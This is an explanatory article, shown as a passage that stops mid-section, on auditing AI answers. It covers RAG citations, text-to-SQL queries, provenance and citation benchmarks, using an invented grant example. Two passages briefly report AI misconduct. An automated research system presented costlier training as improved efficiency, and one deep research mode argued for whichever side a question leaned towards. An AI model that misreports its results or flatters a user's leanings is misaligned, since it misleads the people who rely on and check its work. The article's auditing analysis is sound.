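# Auditing AI answers: retrieved passages, database queries and checkable intermediate steps

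## What it means to check an AI system's answer

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing, and it can answer many questions from that training alone. The reader then has only the answer itself to check. Organisations that want answers about their own records often connect the model to those records. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches text passages for the question and the model answers from them. In text-to-SQL, the model translates the question into a formal query, which a database runs to produce a result. An outsider can inspect the passages in RAG and the query in text-to-SQL. Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the system can establish, with acceptable effort, whether an answer is right and where it went wrong.

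### Retrieved passages and database queries

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG under that name. In their system, a retriever searched a copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of up to 100 words, for the chunks most relevant to the question. A generator, a language model, then received the question and those chunks and wrote the answer. Such a system stores knowledge both in the model's parameters, which are numbers set by training, and in the document collection, which people can read, correct and replace. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that people can inspect the retrieved knowledge. In many later systems, the model also cites the passages as it writes.

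A relational database holds its data in tables, which the PostgreSQL manual's *Concepts* page describes as named collections of rows. The schema lists the tables and their columns, with the type and meaning of each column. People and programs usually query such a database in SQL, a formal language. A query in a language of this kind is called a structured query, and the database executes it exactly as written. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives an example in which a table called Orders has a column for the year, and a user asks how many orders customers placed in 2023. The model must translate "how many" into the instruction COUNT(\*) and "in 2023" into the condition year = 2023. The database does the counting, and it would return the same number if a person had typed the query.

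### The grant example

In this invented example, a foundation holds 40 grant reports, each several pages long and covering one grant. A staff member asks, "How many of our 2024 grants went to schools, and what did they average?" The foundation awarded nine grants to schools in 2024, worth $198,000 in total, so the right answer is nine grants averaging $22,000.

A RAG system fetches six passages from the reports. Four of them describe a 2024 grant to a school, and the user receives this:

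> Four of the 2024 grants went to schools. Ashby Primary received $10,000 (report 7), Corran High $20,000 (report 12), Dale Road School $30,000 (report 23) and Elm Park Academy $20,000 (report 31). The average was $20,000.

Each report number links to the passage. For text-to-SQL the foundation needs a table, so suppose that someone has already gone through the reports and filled one in, with a row for each grant and columns for the recipient, the type of recipient, the year of the award, the year of the report and the amount. The user receives a query and its result:

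```
SELECT COUNT(*), AVG(amount)
FROM grants
WHERE recipient_type = 'school' AND award_year = 2024;

count: 9    average: 22000
```

The WHERE line selects the rows for schools with a 2024 award. The SELECT line counts those rows and averages their amounts.

### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who receives either answer may want to know several things about it, and they are easy to run together:

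1. Does the evidence support each statement? For an answer with citations this is citation support: the cited passage backs the sentence that cites it.
2. Is anything missing? Completeness means that the system has taken into account everything in the collection that bears on the question.
3. Did the system rely on what it shows? A citation or a step is faithful if the system used it to reach the answer.
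4. Did the system answer the right question?

The table sets the two answers above beside two others that the foundation might have received.

| Answer | Support | Completeness | Faithfulness | Right question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four grants averaging $20,000, with a report cited for each grant | Yes, for each grant | No, five grants are missing | The text cannot settle it | Yes |
| Nine grants averaging $22,000, citing only report 7 | No, report 7 covers one grant | Yes | No, report 7 cannot be the source of the totals | Yes |
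| Nine grants averaging $22,000, from the query on the award year | Yes | Yes, if the table is complete | Yes, the database computed the figures from this query | Yes |
| Seven grants averaging $25,000, from a query on the report year | Yes | Yes, for grants reported in 2024 | Yes | No |

The answer with four grants would pass a careful check of its citations. Someone who opened all four reports would find the right school, year and amount in each, but would not learn about the other five grants, which are in reports that the system never gave the model. The only way to find them is to look through the rest of the collection. Researchers' measures of citation quality can miss this kind of omission. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, list "comprehensiveness" among the marks of good citation, but they mean that citations cover the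 key points of the answer. In one of their examples, the user wants to know how long a character in a novel lies in a coma. The answer has citations on the word "novel" and on the book's title, but none on "three months", the fact that the user wanted. A reader can spot that missing citation in the answer itself, but can't tell from the answer with four grants that five others are missing.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of auditability for research agents, which are programs that search the literature and write reports from it. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports, and audit effort is the time an expert needs to verify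 a claim. The first three start from the sources the system retrieved, so an answer that covers only four of nine grants could score perfectly on all three.

An answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. If a model replied "nine grants, averaging $22,000" and cited only report 7, the foundation would get a true answer, but the citation would not back it up. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the correctness of an answer and the support its citations give. The difference may not matter to a user who needs only the number, but a user who has to defend it to a board of trustees would have no supporting citation to show them.

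Faithfulness is harder to see because an answer and its citation can read the same whether or not the model used the cited document. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The answer may have come from the document. It may also have come from training, with the system then finding a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Support and causal effect are worth separating because a system can rely on a passage and misread it.

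Lewis and colleagues already had evidence that retrieved passages are not always the source of an answer. On one set of test questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. They reported this as a strength, because a system that can only copy answers from passages would have scored zero. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, so the figure does not measure memory alone. But an auditor cannot assume that the passages displayed next to a correct answer produced it. This hardly matters for a single grant amount that the auditor has verified, but it matters when the auditor checks ten citations to decide whether to trust the next thousand. Ten correct citations are weak evidence that the system follows the documents if it could have produced those ten facts without them.

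The query on the report year shows the remaining kind of failure, a silent failure, in which a query runs without error but returns a plausible wrong result. Schools often report on a grant the year after they receive it, so the foundation's table holds two years for each grant, and "our 2024 grants" could match either column. Dave and colleagues describe this sort of ambiguity as a persistent difficulty in text-to-SQL. In a film database, for example, "name" might refer to an actor or a director. If the model picks the report year, the database returns seven grants averaging $25,000, all of them real grants to schools. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, watched people who knew SQL work with a text-to-SQL system. Most of the wrong answers were silent failures, and visible failures such as timeouts were the exception. They conclude that a user has to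 compare the generated query with the question asked, since nothing else on the screen would expose the error.

AI systems can also answer the wrong question in work that doesn't involve databases. Rasheed and colleagues describe an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. The system was asked to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, and its paper presented this as improved efficiency. Rasheed and colleagues note that a second AI system reviewing such a paper often sees the same evidence as the system that wrote it. The reviewer can confirm that the results match the methods but miss that both no longer address the original task.

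### Mechanical checks and judgement checks

A mechanical check is one that a program can settle. In the grant example, a program can confirm that report 7 exists, that the figure $10,000 occurs in the cited passage, and that 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 20,000 average 20,000. It can also rerun the query and compare the results. A judgement check needs a person or a model to decide, for example, whether the $10,000 in report 7 is the foundation's grant or money the school raised itself, whether a nursery counts as a school, or whether the staff member meant the year of the award.

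Automation does not turn a judgement check into a mechanical one. To compute provenance soundness, Rasheed and colleagues would have a model score each pair of claim and source between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and count the pairs above a threshold:

soundness = (cited pairs with a score above the threshold) ÷ (all cited pairs)

If three of the four grant citations clear the threshold, soundness is 0.75. The division is exact, but it depends on scores that a model estimates and a threshold that a person chooses. Rasheed and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between subjects. A program that applies this formula to 10,000 citations saves a lot of work, but a person still has to find out how often the scoring model is wrong.

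A different weakness of mechanical checks is that they can confirm an answer to the wrong question. Rerunning the query on the report year will produce seven grants and $25,000 every time. This shows that the database computed those figures from that table, but not whether they are the figures anyone wanted. An auditor who can read the query can settle that by deciding whether award_year or report_year is the right column, without rereading 40 reports.

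### Checking the result and checking the steps

Suppose the foundation's accountant keeps a separate ledger, which lists nine school grants in 2024 with a total of $198,000. Comparing the system's answer with the ledger checks the result. This is the strongest check available when such a ledger exists, but people mostly ask a system questions because they don't have one. The result can also match the ledger despite errors. A system that overlooked one school and counted a museum instead would still arrive at nine. If the result and the ledger disagree, the comparison alone does not show where the mistake is.

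To check the steps, an auditor needs a record of them, which is generally called provenance. W3C, which sets standards for the web, defines provenance in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Database researchers use the word more narrowly, for the relation between a query's output and the records it came from. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates this with a travel website that has one table of agencies and another of tours. A query asks for agencies that offer boat tours, with their telephone numbers. One line of the result, for an agency called HarborCruz, depends on exactly two records, the agency's own entry and its single boat tour, and would disappear if either were removed. For the foundation,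 the equivalent is the list of nine rows behind the count, which a member of staff could use to spot the museum.

A long record of what a system did can still leave out what an auditor needs. Rasheed and colleagues observe that activity logs store the searches, the retrieved papers and the code that ran, but not which piece of evidence supports which claim. The people who evaluated The AI Scientist had the code and the logs, but still needed hours of expert reading to work out what had gone wrong. Rasheed and colleagues include this effort in their definition, calling a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The definition is sensible if it compares checking with the effort of a person doing the research by hand, since almost no human check would take far less effort than a model uses to draft a report in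 minutes.

### Evidence from outside the model

Interpretability researchers instead study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and writing its output. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) does this for citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public parameters. Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They then copied selected activations from one run into the other and measured how far each copy moved the model towards opening a citation or ending the sentence. Many components contributed to the choice between them. One early step marked a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, when the same name had appeared in the document. Altering the activation at that name was enough to restore or prevent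 the citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside writing the answer. They argue that nobody can observe faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone.

Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from single-fact questions with very short documents, so it does not show how larger systems cite. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a foundation's staff would not have if they used a commercial product. They would have the text the system wrote, the passages it retrieved and the queries it executed. Van Dort and Heuss's objection applies to any single answer with citations, although an auditor who can change a passage and ask again has more evidence than one output provides. The objection is much weaker for a database query. Once the query exists, the database computes the nine and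 the $22,000 without the model, so an auditor can tell where those figures came from without the activations. The activations might help explain why the model chose award_year over report_year, but the auditor can read in the query which column it chose and decide whether it is the right one.

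## Checking an answer drawn from retrieved passages

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts its documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, ranks the chunks by how similar their vectors are to the question's, and keeps the top k (six in the grant example). A language model then writes an answer from those chunks and adds citations. Users normally see only the answer and the cited passages, but an auditor with access to the system can also examine the earlier steps.

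### Chunks, vectors and ranking

Chunks are plain text, so even an auditor who doesn't know how the model works can compare them with the original document and check whether a cut has separated facts that belong together. Suppose the title page of a grant report gives the school's name and the year of the award, and page four gives the amount. A chunk from page four might read "the grant of $31,000 paid for two new classrooms", with no school and no year. The search program may rank this chunk too low to be of use, or the model may connect it with the wrong school.

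The vectors are much harder to examine. An embedding model, a neural network that learns to give similar texts similar vectors, turns each chunk into several hundred or several thousand numbers. The similarity between a question and a chunk is usually the inner product of their vectors, q and c:

score = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_d c_d

Here d is the number of coordinates. Suppose there are three, and a question has the vector (0.6, −0.2, 0.5). A chunk with the vector (0.5, 0.1, 0.6) scores 0.30 − 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.58, and one with (0.7, −0.4, 0.1) scores 0.42 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the first chunk ranks higher. An auditor who has the vectors can recompute both scores exactly, but can't argue that the second coordinate of the first chunk should have been −0.1, because nobody has stated what that coordinate stands for. Its meaning can't be inferred from the scores either, because rotating all the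 vectors together changes their coordinates but leaves every inner product the same. Two systems could therefore produce identical rankings from different coordinates.

An auditor can still test the ranking from outside, for example by rewording the question and seeing which chunks change rank. Keyword rankings are easier to dispute because each chunk's score is a sum of contributions from the words it shares with the question.

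A reader also can't tell much from a high score about whether a passage supports a claim. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom. A search for it returns papers that mention the treatment and the symptom, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. The ranking doesn't separate these papers, so someone has to read them.

Somebody chose the cut-off k, and a system can log it. It can also log the next 20 chunks in the ranking with almost no extra work. In the grant example, that log might have contained some of the missing schools.

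### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The model receives the question and the top chunks as text, and an auditor can read exactly what the model received if the system saves that text. The answer may still contain material from elsewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split chatbot answers into single claims and compared each claim with the pages the system had cited or found. The answers mixed evidence from cited pages and uncited search results with knowledge from training. Claims supported by any of these pages were more accurate on average than unsupported claims. So when a cited page doesn't support a claim, an auditor should check the uncited results before concluding that the model made the claim up.

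Citations can also be lost as text passes between models. In many research systems, an orchestrator model divides the work among several researcher models and assembles their notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an orchestrator that paraphrased a note citing Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation. In another case, a researcher model wrote that PwC's three-year, $1 billion investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited page did not contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the model had read but not cited. An auditor with the researchers' notes could repair both citations in minutes, while someone with only the final report would have to search for the sources.

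Reading a cited passage settles whether it supports the sentence, but not whether the citation is faithful.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well an answer's citations support it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces them to ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Precision is the measure that Rasheed and colleagues call provenance soundness. In their simplest form, the two measures are:

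citation precision = (citations whose passage supports the statement) ÷ (all citations)

citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) ÷ (all statements)

Suppose a member of the foundation's staff asks how Corran High used its grant, and the system replies:

> Corran High received $20,000 in 2024 (report 12). It spent the money on a science laboratory (reports 12 and 18). Membership of its science club doubled (report 12). The school plans to apply for another grant.

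Report 12 is the school's own. Report 18 comes from a museum that runs the science club with the school. A member of staff reads both and compares them with the answer:

| Statement | Reports cited | Reports that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Received $20,000 in 2024 | 12 | 12 and 18 |
| Spent it on a laboratory | 12 and 18 | 12 and 18 |
| Club membership doubled | 12 | None, since it rose from 20 to 30 |
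| Plans to apply again | None | 18 |

Three of the answer's four citations support their statements, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. Citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5.

A benchmark that reports only precision or only recall can make a system look better than it is. A system could raise its precision to 1 by deleting the citation on club membership, but the false statement would remain, with nothing to check it against. If the system instead cited both reports after every sentence, recall would rise to 0.75, because the last statement would gain a citation that supports it, but precision would fall to 5/8.

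Whoever applies these definitions still has to make some decisions. The PwC claim needs two pages to support it, one for the investment and one for the percentage. A strict reading of precision would count both citations as failures because neither page supports the whole sentence, even though together they let the reader verify it.

### Citation accuracy in deep research systems

Deep research systems search the web many times for one question and write a long report with citations. Researchers have evaluated these citations in several benchmarks, which use different criteria for correctness.

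*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. A judge model extracts each statement with the web address it cites, merges repeated facts, and checks whether the page's text provides enough evidence for the statement. The calculation leaves out statements without a citation, so citation accuracy here is a form of precision. On this measure, the answer about Corran High would score 0.75.

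*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives a formula that averages citation accuracy across reports, weighting each report equally. If one of two citations is supported in one report and 95 of 100 in another, the average is 72.5%, although 94% of all the citations are supported. A user who wants to know how often a citation will be supported therefore needs to know whether the benchmark averaged over reports or over citations.

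In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research products in August 2025. More than half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The researchers compared every statement in a report with every source the report listed, then calculated citation accuracy and citation thoroughness. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number the system could have given from its listed sources. The Corran High answer could have given five accurate citations and gives three, so its thoroughness is 60%. Thoroughness was 87.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 9.1% for Perplexity's.

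*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests citations in three stages: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. The paper calls the last stage factual accuracy, but this stage measures citation support, because it compares the sentence with the cited page. Its program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the page supports only the last sentence, the paragraph scores one out of four. A program that paired the link with only the last sentence would score it one out of one.

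*DRACO* (2026) uses 100 tasks adapted from requests to Perplexity's research product. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about five of which concern citing the right primary documents. The citation score is based on the weighted points a judge model awards for those criteria, not on the share of citations that are correct. Every sentence in a report could therefore be fully supported, and the report could still score badly because it relied on news articles instead of company filings.

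| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Scores of deep research systems |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The page gives enough evidence for the statement | 78.0% (OpenAI) to 90.2% (Perplexity) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | The source supports the statement; unreadable pages are left out | 39.3% (You.com's ARI) to 79.1% (GPT-5) |
| Onweller and colleagues | The page supports the facts in each sentence that the citation covers | 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) to 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5), among 11 commercial models |
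| *DRACO* | The report cites the primary documents that experts expected | 42.5% (OpenAI o4-mini) to 64.6% (Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6) |

The same product can score very differently in two of these rows. Perplexity's deep research mode had the highest score in the comparison by Du and colleagues, 90.2%, but scored 58.0% with Narayanan Venkit and colleagues a few months later. The questions, the judge models and probably the product itself had changed, so the gap doesn't show that its citations became worse. Gemini's score fell from 81.4% to 50.3% according to the results table in *DeepTRACE*, though the paper's text gives the lower figure as 40.3%.

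The judges also add uncertainty. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people label 100 of the support decisions, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's, which is only moderate agreement. *DRACO* used three models to grade the same reports. Perplexity's best system ranked first with all three, but it scored 70.5% overall with one judge and 50.4% with another. Perplexity employees wrote the benchmark, which is a further reason to treat the ranking with caution. However, they sent tasks back for revision when Perplexity's system scored above 90%, which would have worked against it.

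The most useful result for an auditor may be that citations became less reliable as systems searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 for two models. The share of citations that supported the claims attached to them fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, more than 92% of the links still worked and led to a page on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine. The size of the drop may differ for other models, since the test covered only two, but a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is sound.

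Some systems avoid citation errors by citing very little. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents, and two scored below 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied claims to sources. One of these, Smolagents, scored highest of the three for factual accuracy. Its reports may well be more reliable than the others', but a reader would have to redo the research to find out.

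### Sources that do not exist

A citation can also name a source that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone who looked up the cases would have found nothing. A real case that does not support the lawyer's argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish invented web addresses from pages that had gone offline. They tested links from ten systems and looked up each broken one in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a broken link as stale if the archive held a copy and as invented if it didn't. Between 5% and 18% of the links were broken, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% of all links appeared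 to be invented. For OpenAI's deep research system, 10.1% of links were broken but only 3.5% were counted as invented, so most of its broken links had once worked. For Gemini's, 18.5% were broken and 13.3% were counted as invented.

Rao and colleagues may overcount invented links to obscure pages, although they call their figures a conservative lower bound. Their method counts a real page as invented if the archive never copied it, and the archive is incomplete.

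Programs can fix much of the problem of broken links because they can test whether a link works. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each model, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. Even a perfect link checker would not catch working links that fail to support the claims they are cited for, which is a larger problem. Onweller and colleagues found that more than 94% of the commercial models' links worked, but for most of the models only about half of the citations supported their claims.

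### Why omissions are harder to see than false statements

A reader can check a false statement if it has a citation. If an answer says "Membership doubled (report 12)", the reader can open report 12 and find the figures 20 and 30. But there is no citation to follow for something the answer leaves out, such as the five school grants.

The measure that would reveal omissions is the recall of the search itself:

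retrieval recall = (relevant documents retrieved) ÷ (relevant documents in the collection)

For the answer with four of the nine school grants, retrieval recall is 4/9, or 44%, while citation precision and citation recall are both perfect. A user can count the relevant documents that were retrieved but does not know how many exist. Citation thoroughness does not reflect missing documents either, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate it from the sources that the system listed.

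Their debate questions come closer to measuring omissions, because the researchers knew in advance that those topics had arguments on both sides. Five of the six deep research modes gave only one side in more than half of their answers, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot. GPT-5 also argued for whichever side the question leaned towards. Each answer could look well supported on its own. A user could find the omission by asking the question both ways, but only if they already suspected that there was a second side.

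### The limits of keeping the top k

Some omissions follow from k alone. If a system keeps six chunks and nine reports each describe one relevant grant, at least three grants will be missing however good the ranking is. In general, when each relevant document needs its own chunk:

retrieval recall ≤ k ÷ (number of relevant documents)

A single search that returns only a small number of chunks, k, can't produce a reliable count or average over hundreds of records. Raising k helps, but it gives the model more text to read and more opportunities to mix up facts. A system that searches repeatedly can collect more than k chunks, but it has to decide when to stop without knowing how many relevant documents remain.

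Embeddings also limit which sets of documents a search can retrieve, however well the model is trained. In the simplest case, each embedding has a single coordinate, and four documents have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A question with a positive value ranks 4 and 3 at the top, and a question with a negative value ranks 1 and 2 at the top. No question can retrieve any of the other four possible pairs as its top two, so if the right answer needs documents 1 and 4, the search will miss at least one of them.

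More coordinates make more combinations possible, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that no fixed number is enough for every combination in a collection that keeps growing. They wrote relevance as a table with a row for each question and a column for each document, and showed that the number of coordinates needed depends on a property of the table called its sign rank. To estimate the limit in the best case, they had a program adjust the vectors directly, without using any text, to try to make every pair of documents the top two for some question. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimated that this becomes impossible at about 500,000 documents with 512 coordinates and at about 250 million with 4,096.

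"On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval" also includes a test with real text. The test has 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", each with two correct descriptions. Leading embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100. An older method that ranks by matching keywords did far better.

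The proof alone cannot explain this failure. The collection has far fewer than 250 million documents, and all the correct answers come from just 46 of them, so suitable vectors with 4,096 coordinates exist. The tested models evidently fall well short of what the geometry allows. The test is also unusually demanding because it asks for nearly every possible pair of those 46 documents, which is more unrelated combinations than ordinary users are likely to need. The practical difficulty for an auditor is that a document can have clear text and a complete chunk and still fall below the cut-off because of where its vector lies relative to the others.

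### Logged Boolean searches

Long before RAG, medical researchers developed a method of searching large collections that outsiders can check. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, such as all trials of a drug. The reviewers search databases with Boolean queries, which combine words with AND, OR and NOT. Each document either matches the query or does not. The reviewers record the exact query, the database, the date and the number of results. PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline for such reviews, recommends publishing the full search strategy for every database.

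The foundation could search its 40 reports this way. Suppose the query "school AND 2024" matches 14 reports, and staff read all 14 and find seven grants to schools. A colleague then points out that Elm Park Academy never calls itself a school. Staff change the query to "(school OR academy OR college) AND 2024", which adds three reports. Two of those describe grants to schools, bringing the total to nine. The colleague could find the mistake without understanding the search software, because anyone can see from the query's terms why a report was left out. The colleague could also dispute those terms and measure the effect of changing them.

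Repeating a search is a much weaker check on a deep research system, because its reports can have few links in common. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's system the same cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of shared links by the number of distinct links across both. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report had about 79 links, so two reports would share one or two. The organisations, products and techniques named in the reports overlapped more, with a median of 0.12, but the tenth report still added new names in most categories.

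These results come from one system and one broad prompt, to which thousands of web pages might be relevant. Two different pages can also support the same claim, so the reports may agree more than their links do. But the experiment shows that running such a system again does not check its first search the way rerunning a Boolean query does. Pykälä and Kaski could not tell whether the system had found different pages each time or found similar pages and chosen differently among them.

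An auditor can rerun a vector search and get the same ranking if the operator keeps the same documents, embedding model and settings. Some benchmarks for research agents freeze their documents and search program for this reason. But the auditor still lacks, for each exclusion, a reason that a colleague could dispute.

An open search method can still miss most of the relevant documents. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied lawyers searching about 40,000 documents for a court case. The lawyers could revise their queries until they were satisfied, and they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. Many documents described the same events in words the lawyers did not think of. Neither the queries nor the results would have revealed how much was missing, which Blair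 and Maron discovered by sampling documents that the searches had not returned.

### Sampling the discarded documents

In legal discovery, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to a case. A large company may use a search or a trained classifier to pick them out of hundreds of thousands of files, and nobody intends to read the rest. Lawyers now routinely check the remaining files by drawing a random sample and reading every document in it.

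Suppose they discard 100,000 documents, read 300 of them at random and find nothing relevant. If a share p of the pile were relevant, the probability of finding none in 300 would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

This is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation, 3/300 = 1%. In a pile of 100,000 documents, the sample is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 missed documents. To lower the bound to 100, the lawyers would have to read about 3,000 documents, again without finding a relevant one.

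Whether 1,000 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If it found 9,000, it found at least 90% of the total at this level of confidence. If it found 200, it may have found as few as 17% (200 of 1,200). A lawyer who reports only that "less than 1% of the discarded documents were relevant" doesn't tell the reader what share of the relevant documents the search found.

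Sampling is also a poor way to find a single decisive document. A random sample of 300 documents from 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of including any particular one. The result also depends on whether the people reading the sample recognise the relevant documents.

An auditor can apply the same method to a RAG system with a fixed collection by treating everything outside the retrieved passages as the discarded pile. Sampling whole documents is better than sampling chunks, since a chunk may lack the name or date that makes it relevant. In the grant example, if the six passages came from six different reports, 34 reports remain, five of which describe the missing school grants. An auditor who read ten of the 34 at random would have an 85% chance of finding at least one of the five. Finding one would show that "four grants" was wrong, but it would not give the right number.

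When a system searches the open web, nobody can list all the pages it did not retrieve, so an auditor cannot sample from them. If the system logs its search results, the auditor can sample the pages that were returned but not cited in the report. This can reveal evidence that the system left out, but not evidence that its searches missed.

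## Checking an answer computed by a database query

A text-to-SQL system answers a question in four steps. A language model matches the words of the question to tables, columns and stored values, then writes a query. A database runs the query, and a model usually restates the result as a sentence. An auditor can repeat the database's step exactly, so most of the checking involves the other three.

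### From the question to the query

Each part of the staff member's question about grants has a counterpart in the query, and each could have had a different one:

| Words in the question | In the query | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| "our grants" | FROM grants | A separate table of approved applications |
| "to schools" | recipient_type = 'school' | Nurseries or colleges as well |
| "2024" | award_year = 2024 | report_year = 2024 |
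| "how many" | COUNT(\*) | The number of schools, if one school received two grants |
| "what did they average" | AVG(amount) | The average per school |

Schema linking is the matching of words to tables and columns. Dave and colleagues list matching words to stored values as a further difficulty. A model given only column names can't determine whether the table holds 'school', 'School' or a code such as 'S', so it often needs sample values too. The number of possible matches grows with the size of the database, and databases in the Spider 2.0 benchmark often have more than a thousand columns.

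Dave and colleagues define the model's output as the most probable query:

chosen query = the Q that maximises Pr(Q | q, S)

Pr(Q | q, S) is the probability of query Q given the question q and the schema S. Suppose everyone at the foundation dates a grant by the year of its award. If this convention appears in neither the question nor the schema, the model can pick the most probable query and still answer the wrong question. Adding the convention to the description of the award_year column would help.

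The query from the grant example was:

```
SELECT COUNT(*), AVG(amount)
FROM grants
WHERE recipient_type = 'school' AND award_year = 2024;
```

The clauses are easiest to read starting with FROM, which names the table of 40 rows. WHERE keeps the nine rows that meet both of its conditions. COUNT(\*) counts those rows, and AVG(amount) divides the sum of their amounts, $198,000, by nine to get $22,000.

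### What running the query guarantees

The same query on the same data usually gives the same result. Exceptions include queries that use today's date or a random number, and queries that keep only the top row when two rows tie for first. The operator has to keep a copy of the data because someone may later add a grant to the table.

The database also takes every row of the table into account. It may use an index to skip rows that cannot meet the conditions, but the result is the same as if it had tested them all. Unlike a search that keeps the top k passages, a query has no cut-off unless somebody writes one into it.

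Finally, the count comes from running the query, so what the model learned in training can affect it only through the query's text.

None of this shows that the table is correct or that the query matches the question. The best published system that Dave and colleagues found on BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, matched the results of human-written reference queries on 81.67% of the test questions.

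### Tracing a result to its rows

Database researchers distinguish three kinds of provenance, and a table with three rows is enough to show how they differ:

| Row | recipient | recipient_type | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Ashby Primary | school | 10,000 |
| r2 | Corran High | school | 20,000 |
| r3 | Marlow Museum | museum | 15,000 |

The query `SELECT DISTINCT recipient_type FROM grants` lists each type of recipient once, so its result has two lines, "school" and "museum".

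Why-provenance gives the sets of rows that are each enough to produce a line in the result. For "school" these are {r1} and {r2}, because either row is enough on its own. For "museum" there is only {r3}, so deleting r3 would remove that line. Where-provenance gives the cells from which the database copied a value, which for "school" are the recipient_type cells of r1 and r2. This distinction comes from Buneman and Tan's *Why and Where*.

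How-provenance, which came later, records how the rows combine. It uses a plus sign for alternatives and a multiplication sign for rows that the query needs together, so "school" has the provenance r1 + r2. Suppose a second table lists payments, and the foundation paid Ashby Primary in two instalments, p1 and p2. A query that joins the tables and lists the recipients gives Ashby Primary the provenance r1 × p1 + r1 × p2. Replacing every symbol with 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, the number of times Ashby Primary appears in the result if the query doesn't remove duplicates. An auditor can see from this expression that one grant will count twice.

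Totals and averages need some extra machinery, because the database computes them instead of copying them from a cell. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) treats a count as a kind of sum and obtains an average from a sum and a count. In simplified notation, the average school grant in the small table is:

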